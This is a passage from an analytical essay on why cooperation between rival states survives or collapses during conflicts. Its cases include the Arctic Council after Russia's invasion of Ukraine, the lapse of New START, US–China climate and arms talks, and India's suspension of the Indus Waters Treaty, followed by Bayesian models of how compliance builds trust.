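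Koivurova and Shibata tested this by reading official statements and lists of delegations, and by interviewing civil servants who dealt with cooperation with Russia. They promised the officials complete anonymity, so readers can't check the interviews. Some officials would answer only by email. Koivurova and Shibata called their review preliminary, and it ends in February 2023.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | After the invasion |
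|---|---|---|
| Arctic Council | Soft law | Seven members stopped attending |
| Barents Euro-Arctic Council | Soft law | Other members suspended activities involving Russia |
| Council of the Baltic Sea States | Soft law | Other members suspended Russia, which then left |
| Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement | Treaty | Parties met with Russia and agreed on rules |
| Norwegian–Russian fisheries commission | Treaty | Set the next year's quotas after meeting online |
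| Finnish–Russian border waters commission | Treaty | Met online for basic business only |
| Three agreements negotiated at the Arctic Council | Treaties | Stayed in force, but mostly on paper |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) | Treaty | Members voted to suspend Russia |

The soft-law bodies clearly did worse than the binding agreement on central Arctic fisheries. One official said that online meetings under the agreement went on "as if nothing has happened", and in November 2022 all ten parties, including Russia and China, met in South Korea and approved their rules of procedure by consensus. Russia took part only sporadically in the scientific meetings, though.

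The three agreements negotiated at the Council fit the hypothesis less well. The parties to the science agreement decided in 2019 that the Council's chair would host their meetings, so those meetings stopped when the Council did. Much of the practical work on search and rescue and oil spills also went through one of the Council's working groups. By 2022, nobody was developing the science agreement, which had been the best evidence of the Council's resilience in 2017.

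ICES, which coordinates marine research, is the clearest exception. It has a treaty but can take decisions by majority, and in March 2022 its members suspended Russia by 18 votes to one, with one abstention. This suggests that a treaty gives better protection when combined with a consensus rule. Consensus alone gave little protection in the Baltic council, where the other members found a way to exclude Russia anyway. The central Arctic fisheries talks had both a treaty and a consensus rule, as do the Antarctic meetings, and Russia kept its seat in each.

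Governments also tend to write treaties about things they need, which complicates the comparison. Russia operates a dam that controls the level of Lake Inari in Finland, and the Finns can't wait for the war to end before they discuss it. Cod quotas in the Barents Sea have to be set every year. Koivurova and Shibata acknowledged that border and fisheries cooperation kept working because it dealt with daily issues of immediate importance. If so, the importance of the subject may explain both why the treaty was written and why it survived.

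The Council's own agreements are binding but add little to what states were already doing. The search and rescue agreement, for example, mostly repeats duties from older global conventions. The Council's agreements remained in force while the work under them largely stopped, which is some evidence that need matters more than legal form in keeping cooperation going.

In 2013 Finland proposed giving the Council a treaty, but the other members rejected the idea. Koivurova and Shibata thought that with a treaty, there would have been no serious debate in 2022 about whether the Council could survive. They are probably right about the Council's legal existence. But the other seven members stopped going to meetings without ever suspending Russia's membership, and a treaty would have prevented that only if it had obliged them to attend.

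### Why it stopped this time

The Council had the same basic design in 2022 as in 2014, so its design can't explain why it survived Russia's annexation of Crimea but not the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The obvious difference is scale. Russia took Crimea quickly and with little fighting, whereas in 2022 it tried to conquer a large European country, and Council members Finland and Sweden felt threatened enough to apply to join NATO. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because Norway still agreed fish quotas with Russia in autumn 2022.

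Russia's chairmanship made it harder to carry on as normal in 2022 than after the annexation of Crimea, when Canada held the chair. The other members would have had to travel to Russia as guests of the government that had just invaded Ukraine, and the seven mentioned this in their statement. The chairmanship may well explain why they acted within a week, but it doesn't explain why the freeze has lasted. Russia gave up the chair in May 2023, and senior officials still weren't meeting more than three years later.

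The best explanation of why the Council stopped while other cooperation with Russia continued is that stopping did little immediate harm. When the seven stayed away, projects stalled and reports were late, but this didn't deplete fish stocks or endanger astronauts, as ending cooperation on fisheries or space could have. The seven could also continue some projects without Russia. The harm came slowly and fell mostly on scientists and Arctic communities rather than on the ministers who made the decision. The scale of the invasion explains why the Council stopped in 2022 rather than in 2014.

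Byers attributed the resilience of cooperation to two causes, habit and mutual need. The Council's members had been meeting for 25 years, and Russians and Americans had been living together on the space station for 21, so both groups had strong habits of cooperation. But the station's partners needed each other to keep it in orbit, while the Council's members needed each other mainly to do better research. Byers was right about the station and wrong about the Council, which suggests that need mattered more than habit. Even in space, the sale of Russian rocket engines and the launch of European satellites on Soyuz rockets ended despite the habit of cooperation, though he had cited both as evidence of resilience.

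His points about consensus and soft law need revising too. He thought consensus would keep powerful states in the Council. It did protect Russia from expulsion, but it couldn't make the other members attend. Soft law helped states create the Council, but it also made it easier for them to abandon it later.

Byers could reply that the Council didn't collapse. All eight members still belong to it, they managed two changes of chairmanship during the war, and their experts were talking again within about two years. Personal relationships from the earlier period may have helped. But that would suggest only that habit helps states restart cooperation, which is a weaker claim than his claim that habit helps them keep it going.

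### The missing data

Russia has about half of the Arctic's coastline and territory, so climate scientists lose a lot of data when they can't work there. Conway reports that by May 2024, all the Russian monitoring bases in an international Arctic science network, nearly a third of the network's total, were offline. He says that the loss of Russian data has made global climate models less reliable, and that gaps in ocean and ecological data make storm and sea ice forecasts less accurate.

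The location of the missing stations matters more than their number. If a network lost a third of its stations at random, the margin of error on an Arctic average would grow by about 22 per cent, assuming the readings were independent. Losing every station in one country can bias the average itself. Suppose the Russian half of the Arctic had warmed by 4 degrees and the other half by 3. The true average would be 3.5, but scientists without Russian readings would get 3, and building more stations in Canada wouldn't correct the error.

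The pause at the Council accounts for only part of this loss. Some Western funding agencies no longer allow work with Russian experts, and some researchers have lost contracts after visiting Russia. Russia has withheld ocean and weather data that it considers sensitive, and a law in force since September 2025 lets its security services monitor scientific institutions' dealings with foreigners. Russian authorities arrested Aleksei Dudarev, a public health researcher, for treason after he contributed to the Council's pollution monitoring programme. They alleged that his work had helped Norwegian intelligence. These actions seem inconsistent with Moscow's calls for the Council to return to full work. Even if it does, Russian scientists may be too afraid to contribute much.

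### Lessons from the Cold War

Conway thinks scientific cooperation in the Arctic is in some ways more restricted now than during the Cold War. He looks at three periods when such cooperation worked.

The earliest exchange began with the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, in which 67 countries eventually took part. Its organisers expected governments to be secretive, so they created shared data centres in the United States, the Soviet Union and a group of other countries. The Soviet Union still withheld weather observations from sensitive Arctic sites until the mid-1980s, and the United States refused reciprocal flights over the pole because they might expose missile defences in Alaska. Soviet institutes compensated by sending more non-sensitive data than the rules required. The exchange was uneven but lasted, and the organisers issued a new data catalogue in 1962, the year of the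 Cuban missile crisis.

In 1973, the five countries with polar bears agreed to protect them. The United States had blocked Soviet proposals for a multi-year hunting ban, and the Soviets had vetoed an American interim agreement. Norway and Canada then helped broker a compromise that left each government to enforce the rules through its own laws.

The last case is the "Grey Zone" in the Barents Sea, where Norway and the Soviet Union claimed overlapping waters. In January 1977, as talks began, Norway arrested a foreign ministry secretary for spying for Moscow and expelled six Soviet diplomats. The talks continued, partly because the negotiators agreed on how to manage the fish and set the boundary dispute aside. The Soviets tried to add the status of Svalbard, a Norwegian Arctic archipelago, to the talks, but Norway refused.

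Conway concludes from these cases that cooperation works when governments value the other side's data more than they fear sharing their own, and when scientists agree on the problem and have some freedom to solve it. He also thinks arrangements should be narrow and flexible, and allow unequal contributions. He recommends that the Council's working groups meet in person on the sidelines of other organisations' meetings, and that countries such as India or Türkiye hold shared data on behalf of both sides.

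These suggestions are sensible, but all three of his main cases are successes, and without failures to compare them with, it is hard to know which conditions mattered. He does mention that there was almost no technical cooperation in the Arctic before Stalin's death in 1953, which suggests that a hostile enough government can prevent cooperation however it is designed.

The Geophysical Year also differs from the Arctic Council in its military involvement, which matters for any plan to leave military security off an agenda. Armed forces on both sides wanted to know about polar weather, ocean currents and magnetism, and military budgets paid for much of the research. That made the data more sensitive, but it also gave powerful institutions in each country a self-interested reason to keep the exchange going. The Arctic Council's founders kept military disputes out, but this also excluded some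 of the people who might have had the most reason to defend its work.

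## When one side refuses the separation

When seven members of the Arctic Council stopped meeting Russia in 2022, they didn't state any conditions for returning. By contrast, China, Russia and India have each told a rival since 2021 that work on a common danger, or a common river, would depend on how the rival behaved elsewhere. Each time, the rival wanted to keep the issue separate but couldn't, because both governments have to agree to the separation.

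### Washington as the refuser

The United States linked arms control to other disputes decades before it objected to Russia doing so. According to the State Department record, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggested that Nixon use his first meeting with the Soviet ambassador, in February 1969, to warn that "a Berlin crisis could throw a shadow over our relations".

Three years later, the Soviets had a good reason to apply the same rule to Nixon. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, he announced that American forces were mining the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong. American bombs had already hit Soviet merchant ships there in April. In the same speech, Nixon told the Soviets that the two countries were close to agreements on arms and trade. Although he was the best-known advocate of linkage, he urged them not to give up these agreements for Hanoi's sake.

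The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to go ahead with the summit. He and Nixon signed two agreements, which *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) traces to the strategic arms limitation talks (SALT). One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years and the other limited missile defences. Brezhnev acted out of self-interest, because Nixon had visited Beijing in February and cancelling the summit would have left the Americans on better terms with China than with the Soviet Union.

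In 1980 the United States had the grievance, and it decided differently. President Carter and Brezhnev had signed a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, though he said he still believed it was in the American interest. The Senate never voted on it.

The treaty may already have been failing before the invasion, since many senators had opposed it all autumn. Both countries also largely respected its limits for years without ratifying it, until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. But Carter's decision complicates the Cold War precedent that Sullivan (2023) cited in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*. The superpowers kept arms control separate in 1972 because the aggrieved side chose to, and Carter made the opposite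 choice when the United States was the aggrieved side in 1980.

### Russia's answer to Sullivan

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

In January 2023, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned that the New START treaty might expire in 2026 without a replacement. Reuters' *Russia warns US* (2023) reported that Moscow blamed American efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it in Ukraine. Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, arguing that Russia couldn't let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking its defeat.

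Sullivan's offer that June included talks on what would follow New START, and he said the United States would respect the treaty's main limits as long as Russia did. Washington had stopped sending Russia the treaty's day-to-day notifications the day before. It was retaliating for Russia's suspension of the same treaty, so this wasn't linkage.

Russia took six months to reject a U.S. offer of nuclear arms talks. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, at first called the offer "important and positive" (Bugos, 2023, *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*). By August, Russian officials were saying that arms control "cannot be isolated from the general geopolitical and military-strategic context" (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024, *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*). The United States sent a written proposal in September, and in December the Russian foreign ministry rejected it as "completely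 inappropriate and absolutely untimely".

In January 2024, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said the Americans wanted to separate talks on strategic stability from the issue of Ukraine. Russia couldn't accept that, he said in a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, while the West waged a "hybrid war" against it. He didn't rule out future talks, but TASS's *Russia told US in December its strategic stability proposals are unacceptable* reported that Moscow stood by its proposals of December 2021, which would have barred NATO from expanding and required it to pull its forces back from eastern Europe.

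Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, replied that Russia had linked arms control to other politics in a way nobody had since the Cold War. He limited the claim to the period since the Cold War, which excludes what Carter did in 1980.

### What kept running

Russia refused the talks but didn't start building up its arsenal. In January 2024, as Flatoff and Kimball reported, the State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2023. The department couldn't verify this because Russia had stopped supplying data.

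The narrowest arrangements did best. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other before testing long-range missiles. Sullivan promised to continue these notices and those for major strategic exercises, and Russia also said it would keep announcing its launches. A government that mistakes a test for an attack might fire back, so each side is safer if the other knows what is coming, and gains very little by hiding a test. Even impatient governments can keep such an agreement, and because this one was never part of New START, it didn't end with that treaty.

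Russia found it easier to refuse the rest of the cooperation because these notices continued, and they were the part that was most useful and took the least effort. The PIR Center article against compartmentalization cited the working risk reduction centres and the warhead ceilings as evidence that the two countries could contain the danger without new talks.

### After New START

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. By then the two governments had partly swapped positions. In autumn 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same and didn't upset the balance, for example by building up its missile defences. Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026) mentions no condition about Ukraine. The offer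 was close to the narrow nuclear deal that Russia had dismissed two years earlier.

President Trump called the idea "good" but eventually turned it down, saying he wanted a completely new agreement. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. But China won't join a broader treaty, and Russia says one must also count British and French weapons.

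These are disputes about nuclear weapons, so Russia's refusal of separation doesn't fully explain why New START has no successor. The refusal did waste time, though. New START took about a year to negotiate, and Russia turned down talks more than two years before the treaty expired. In September 2026, three years after Sullivan had offered to begin talks, Peskov said that negotiations on a replacement would be long and meticulous and should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

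Contacts have recovered a little as Washington and Moscow have talked about ending the war. On the day New START expired, the two governments agreed to restore the high-level military contacts they had suspended in 2021. Their officials had met in Abu Dhabi during settlement talks among American, Russian and Ukrainian delegations. American diplomats met the Russians in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a wider nuclear treaty, and planned to meet the Chinese the next day.

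Russia still hasn't accepted separation. In June 2026, Ryabkov told Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government newspaper, that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia. In October, three weeks after Peskov's remark, Ryabkov said he saw no basis for arms control talks with Washington, according to RIA Novosti (2026).

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in a four-point text that also covers refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Hilotin noted in *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026) that the text set no deadline or format for the dialogue. The next day, Ryabkov told Interfax (2026) that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, and that nuclear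 risks couldn't be considered apart from everything else that affects strategic stability. He called this a permanent part of Russia's position.

### The oasis and the desert

The United States and China together produce more than 40 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. In January 2021, a week after President Biden took office, his climate envoy, John Kerry, called climate a "standalone issue". He promised that the United States wouldn't trade away its other complaints about China, such as the theft of intellectual property, to get a climate deal.

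Kerry was probably trying to reassure Americans who feared he would give too much away, but the Chinese government took his words as a demand. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day that cooperation in particular fields wasn't like a greenhouse flower that can bloom in winter. In September 2021, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the best-known version of the argument in a video call with Kerry. He said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too.

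The prediction looked wrong at first, because two months later the two countries surprised the Glasgow climate conference with a joint declaration promising to cut methane and set up a working group. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. On 5 August, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate and the fight against illegal drugs.

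Kerry objected that China was punishing the whole world rather than the United States, and developing countries most of all. Suspending the climate talks probably did little damage. Xi and Biden agreed to resume them in November, just over three months later. In the meantime, China kept building wind and solar power at a record pace for its own reasons, such as cleaner air and a large export industry. China lost little by stopping the talks because so little of its climate policy depended on them.

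While Chinese forces were firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan, Beijing cancelled military meetings with the United States, including a series meant to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft at sea. Regular military contacts didn't resume until Xi and Biden met again in November 2023. If a collision had happened in those fifteen months, the two militaries would have had fewer ways to deal with it.

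China's next refusal concerned nuclear weapons. The two countries held a rare round of arms control talks in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that Beijing had put off the next round. He said that American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the "political atmosphere" for the talks, and that Washington would have to respect China's core interests if it wanted them to resume. The State Department accused China of following Russia's lead.

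Taiwan may not have been the whole explanation. A year earlier, Sullivan had complained that China wouldn't disclose the size of its nuclear forces, give notice of its launches or say much about its build-up. Beijing has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. A government that doesn't want to discuss its missiles loses nothing by suspending talks, and it can blame the other side for the suspension. Yet in September 2024, two months after halting the talks, China notified Washington before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

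### A treaty that outlived three wars

Pakistan relies for most of its farming on three rivers, the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab, which flow through territory that India controls before reaching Pakistan. The Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered in 1960, gives Pakistan most of the water in these western rivers and gives India three eastern rivers. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if the designs meet strict rules. A joint commission exchanges data and handles objections.

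India and Pakistan fought wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999, and the treaty stayed in force through all of them. India even kept paying its share of the cost of Pakistan's new canals in the 1960s. The treaty may have lasted partly because it divided the rivers instead of requiring the two countries to manage them together, so they could keep to it with very little contact. India also had few dams that it could have used to break the treaty.

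On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" the next day. India would restore the treaty only if Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" renounced support for cross-border terrorism, according to Dawn's *Pakistan hails Hague court's supplemental award in Indus Waters case*. The two countries were fighting within three weeks.

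India hasn't cut off the water, and without large storage dams on the western rivers it couldn't hold back much. According to The New Indian Express' *Update Indus Waters Treaty for a changed era*, India has stopped routine exchanges of data, suspended the joint meetings and sped up power projects such as Ratle, on the Chenab. It still sent Pakistan flood alerts during the monsoon, on humanitarian grounds. Pakistani officials say they have seen unusual changes in the rivers' flow. The chairman of Pakistan's senate said that any attempt to block Pakistan's share would be "an act of war" (Arab News, *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’*, 2026).

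### Whether a binding treaty is safe

The Indus treaty is a hard test for the view that binding treaties survive a crisis better than soft law. A partner can leave the space station partnership on a year's notice, but the Indus treaty has no exit clause. It lasts until India and Pakistan ratify another treaty to end it. It also sends disputes to outsiders, either a neutral expert or a court of arbitration.

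The law worked as its supporters would have hoped. Pakistan asked a court of arbitration to rule on the treaty's status, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Indus Waters Western Rivers Arbitration* (2026) records a three-day hearing that ended on 28 April 2026. On 31 August, the court held that neither the treaty nor international law allowed India to place the treaty in abeyance. According to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), it also ordered three interim measures limiting work on the Ratle plant until a neutral expert decides about the design, probably in July 2027. In a release carried by the Daily Observer's *Pakistan welcomes hague court ruling on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), Pakistan's government quoted the finding that the treaty "remains fully in force".

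India ignored the ruling. It had taken no part in the case, and its foreign ministry, quoted by IANS (2026), called the court "illegally constituted", saying the World Bank had set it up in breach of the treaty's terms. That objection relied on the dispute rules of a treaty that India said was in abeyance. On 20 November, a ministry spokesman said India's position had not changed at all, according to India.com's *'Absolutely no change'*.

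So the treaty is still legally in force, but most of the cooperation under it has stopped. The same was true of New START between 2023 and 2026, and has been true of the three agreements negotiated at the Arctic Council since 2022. A binding treaty makes it legally harder for a government to leave and gives the other side a good case in court, but it doesn't ensure that engineers keep sending data. The treaty's legal status may still prove useful later, because if relations improve, India can start complying again without either country's parliament having to approve anything new.

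The treaty's weak point was that India sits upstream and Pakistan depends on it for water, while Pakistan supplies nothing comparable in return. India gives up very little by ignoring the treaty and gains the freedom to build on the rivers, whereas any partner that left the space station would lose the whole project.

India also wanted different terms. In 2023 and again in 2024, before the Pahalgam attack, it had asked Pakistan to change the treaty, and it still offers to renegotiate. Its arguments about melting glaciers, growing populations and the need for clean power have nothing to do with terrorism. The attack gave India a reason to stop obeying rules it already disliked, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive mattered.

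### The case for refusing

It is tempting to treat refusal as plain irresponsibility, especially when the danger is nuclear war. The refusers have better arguments than that.

One objection is that separation favours whoever chooses the issue. Washington wanted to know more about Russian and Chinese missiles, so it proposed to discuss them separately from everything else, without preconditions. It didn't propose the same for NATO's expansion or arms sales to Taiwan. Under this arrangement, a rival gets what it wants in one field and goes on doing harm in the others. The PIR Center called Russia's programme "a set lunch, not a choice of dishes from the menu", meaning that its parts had to be taken together.

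Separation may even make the harm easier to inflict. In the 1960s, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that two countries that feel safe from nuclear war with each other may take more risks short of it, an idea later called the stability–instability paradox. Western governments held back some weapons from Ukraine because they feared escalation. From Russia's point of view, talks that eased this fear would have helped the United States send Ukraine more weapons.

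Those who refuse the separation also say that the danger and the conflict are the same problem. According to the PIR Center article, the main threat to Russia was the prospect of a major war starting near its borders, not the number of American warheads. A cap on warheads doesn't address that threat. In Ernst Haas's terms, this linkage is substantive rather than tactical.

A country may also refuse because of past experience. Russia can point to the United States' withdrawal from the treaty on missile defences in 2002, as well as to NATO's expansion, which the PIR Center complains about. Some cooperation is also hard to defend to the public. *The New Indian Express* said it was difficult to expect India to keep sharing river data with a country that India accuses of sending gunmen to kill its citizens. India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, told the COP31 climate conference in November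 2026 that cooperation couldn't "be divorced from the broader environment in which countries engage", according to *River sharing can't ignore bilateral ties* in The Indian Express.

The argument that danger and conflict are one problem is the best of these, but it applies to some dangers and not others. A useful test is whether settling the wider dispute would shrink the danger. If it wouldn't, the two are linked only because a government linked them. Russia has a point about nuclear war, because peace in Ukraine would make it less likely. But settling the dispute between China and the United States over Taiwan wouldn't change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and ending terrorism in Kashmir wouldn't stop the Chenab from flooding.

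Even for nuclear weapons, Russia claims more than the argument supports. The war makes a false alarm more dangerous, but the two sides can reduce the chance of a false alarm without settling the war first. That is presumably why Russia kept announcing its missile launches.

### The danger both sides share

Refusing can be rational for a government that thinks it could win a concession, even though it is exposed to the danger too. Suppose that a year without talks adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do each rival 1,000 units of harm. The refuser's expected loss is 1 unit. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of winning a concession worth 15 units, its expected gain is 1.5 units, which is more than the expected loss.

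The concession only moves value from one rival to the other, but each rival also loses 1 from the extra danger, so together they lose 2. Countries outside the conflict lose as well. A government that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore refuse more often than is good for the world, which was roughly Kerry's complaint in 2022.

It also has to be right about the concession, and the record there is poor.

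| Refusal | What stopped | What continued | What the refuser wanted | Did it get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980 | Ratification of SALT II | The treaty's limits, until 1986 | Soviet troops out of Afghanistan | Only in 1989 |
| China, 2022 | Climate, military and police cooperation | China's own emissions policy | No more official visits to Taiwan | No |
| Russia, 2023 | New START data, talks on a successor | Warhead limits, launch notices | A new security order in Europe | No |
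| China, 2024 | Arms control talks | Notice of a missile test | An end to arms sales to Taiwan | No |
| India, 2025 | River data, joint meetings, design rules | Flood alerts | An end to Pakistani support for militants | Not by India's account |

A defender of linkage could say that refusals work by deterrence, which is harder to see. Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of flying to Taipei, and Beijing's reaction in 2022 may have influenced that choice. But that reaction included large military exercises around the island, which probably worried Washington and Taipei more than the loss of some climate meetings.

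Even the governments that refused the separation seem to have thought some cooperation was too dangerous to link to the wider conflict. Russia kept announcing launches to a country it accused of waging war on it, and India sent flood alerts to a country it had recently bombed. In both cases, silence could have killed people quickly, and the government that stayed silent would have been blamed. Governments found it much easier to give up shared forecasts, inspections and routine data. These also save lives, but more slowly, and it is harder to identify the people saved.

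However, the cooperation that survives depends heavily on goodwill. India now sends its flood alerts as a humanitarian gesture rather than a treaty duty, so it can decide when to send them and how much to include. Pakistan may learn that a flood is coming, but without the routine river data it can't plan as well for the next one.

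## Whether sealed-off cooperation builds wider trust

Launch notices and flood alerts can save lives even if the governments that exchange them never become friendlier. Many supporters of cooperation between rivals also expect governments that work together on one danger to trust each other more on other issues, the spillover that functionalists predicted.

For that to happen, three premises have to be true:

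1. The cooperation reveals whether the other side is reliable.
2. That lesson carries over to other issues.
3. The lesson reaches the people who decide about the conflict.

Governments usually protect cooperation from a wider conflict by keeping it cheap, narrow and technical, and this makes all three premises harder to satisfy.

### What a rival's compliance reveals

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is reliable, meaning that it generally keeps its promises even when doing so requires sacrifice. Otherwise the rival is an opportunist, which keeps promises only when doing so suits it. The two sides agree to exchange weather data, and the rival's data arrive on time. There is a 95 per cent chance that a reliable rival would send its data on time, and a 90 per cent chance that an opportunist would, because sending weather data requires almost no sacrifice.

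Bayes' theorem gives the belief the government should now hold. It divides the chance that the rival is reliable and complies by the total chance that it complies:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.31.

The government has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the agreement requires something costly, such as letting foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory, and an opportunist would comply only 40 per cent of the time. If the rival complies, the belief becomes

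(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.50.

It would take sixteen rounds of easy compliance to raise the belief that a state is trustworthy as much as one round of compliance that requires sacrifice, and that assumes each round is an independent test. If an opportunist sends its data every year for the same selfish reason, sixteen years of data provide little more evidence about its trustworthiness than one year does.

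Cooperation that requires little sacrifice can also damage trust more easily than it builds it. If the weather data failed to arrive, the government's belief that its rival is reliable would fall from 0.30 to 0.18, even though a reliable rival's equipment can break too. NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had similar trouble after they agreed in 1962 to exchange satellite weather data. The Soviet data came late and were worse than the Americans had expected, partly because the Soviets lacked the technology to process them, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 report to the US Congress, *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*. A joint study of space medicine from the same period didn't appear until 1975, largely because the Soviets took up to two years to reply.

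The political scientist Andrew Kydd found a similar condition for costly signals, which are gestures that a government makes at some risk to itself. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In the example, the gap between 0.95 and 0.40 is this difference in willingness. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects.

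A deal is most likely to last when neither side is tempted to cheat, but even an opportunist would keep such a deal. Russia stayed on the space station after 2022, but leaving would have meant losing the whole project, so staying is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model with a related tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building trust in the long term. Strong incentives to comply make it harder to tell who would have complied without them.

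Kydd also supplies the best objection to this pessimism. In *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000), he modelled the common intuition that trust has to start with small gestures, and found that such gestures can overcome mistrust. A government would not open a weapons laboratory to a rival that had never even sent it weather data. The American scientists who advised the Office of Technology Assessment in 1984 wanted to start with modest exchanges, with a large joint mission as a possible long-term goal.

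Small steps build trust because larger ones can follow, and sealing off cooperation often prevents that. If two governments protect their exchange of weather data by agreeing never to discuss anything more sensitive, they will stay at the stage where compliance reveals least about whether the other side can be trusted.

### From one issue to another

Contrary to the example's assumption, a rival that keeps its word on one issue may not be likely to keep it on others. A government can keep its agreements on spacecraft while breaking those on borders, because different ministries handle the two and it wants different things from each.

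Suppose the 30 per cent belief concerns only whether the rival is reliable in space. Suppose also that a rival that is reliable in space has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable about borders, and one that isn't has a 20 per cent chance. Before any cooperation, the government would then see a 29 per cent chance that its rival is reliable about borders. Compliance in space would raise this to 35 per cent if it required a significant sacrifice, but would leave it unchanged if it required little.

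Sealing cooperation off further weakens the link between cooperation and wider trust. Under compartmentalization, both governments agree that a border dispute is no reason to stop working together in space. Once a government has asked its rival to ignore an invasion when judging the space programme, it's hard to argue that the programme should affect how the rival views the invasion.

NASA applied a lesson from its disappointing exchange of the 1960s when it negotiated a new agreement with the Soviet Academy in 1971. The Soviets wanted general wording, but NASA insisted on goals that were as specific as possible. The lesson was useful for writing space agreements but had no obvious bearing on the conflicts over Berlin and Vietnam.

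### Who learns the lesson

In the autumn of 1973, George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, visited Moscow to prepare for a joint flight. Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria, and the American and Soviet academies of science were exchanging letters about Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident. *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project, quotes Low as saying that "neither of these subjects came up at any time during our visit".

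This silence probably helped the project, but it also meant that the engineers couldn't influence either dispute. *The New York Times* interpreted the warm welcome given to Low's team as a deliberate sign that Moscow still wanted cooperation. If so, Soviet leaders were using the project to advertise a policy they had already chosen, and hadn't adopted that policy because their engineers had come to trust Americans.

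*Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (2026) models a harsher version of this gap. Enemies on the front line can learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, for example by observing a local ceasefire, but their cooperation remains fragile as long as their superiors have reasons to continue the fighting. Policies that encourage cooperation on the ground therefore also need credible limits on the commanders' incentives to disrupt it.

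Astronauts and fisheries scientists have no more say over a war than soldiers do. In 2022, NASA's head of human spaceflight saw no sign that her Russian counterparts were less committed to the International Space Station. Her trust in them may have been justified, but neither she nor they controlled what Russia did in Ukraine.

### Evidence from shared rivers

The main statistical evidence on spillover comes from environmental cooperation. Ide (2018), in *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?*, studied whether rival states were more likely to reconcile after signing an agreement on shared fresh water or a cross-border nature reserve. Ide's *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics* reports that the statistical analysis covered 1946 to 2010 and used 3,164 observations, each for one pair of states in one year, and that Ide then compared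 20 cases systematically and examined six in greater depth.

He found that an agreement with concrete provisions for cooperation made reconciliation significantly more likely over the next five years. But it helped only when the two states had already begun to reconcile, and it was rarely the most important cause. It worked best when both countries were politically stable, paid a lot of attention to the environment and had cooperated on it before.

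In *International water cooperation and environmental peacemaking*, Ide and Detges (2018) counted friendly dealings over water, including scientific exchanges, economic support and supportive statements, rather than agreements, because some agreements exist only on paper. They placed pairs of states that shared a river basin between 1956 and 2006 on a five-level scale, from severe rivalry to a security community, in which war is almost unthinkable. The more friendly dealings a pair had in the previous ten years, the more likely it was to move towards the peaceful end of the scale in a given year. The link was weaker when they counted only the previous five years.

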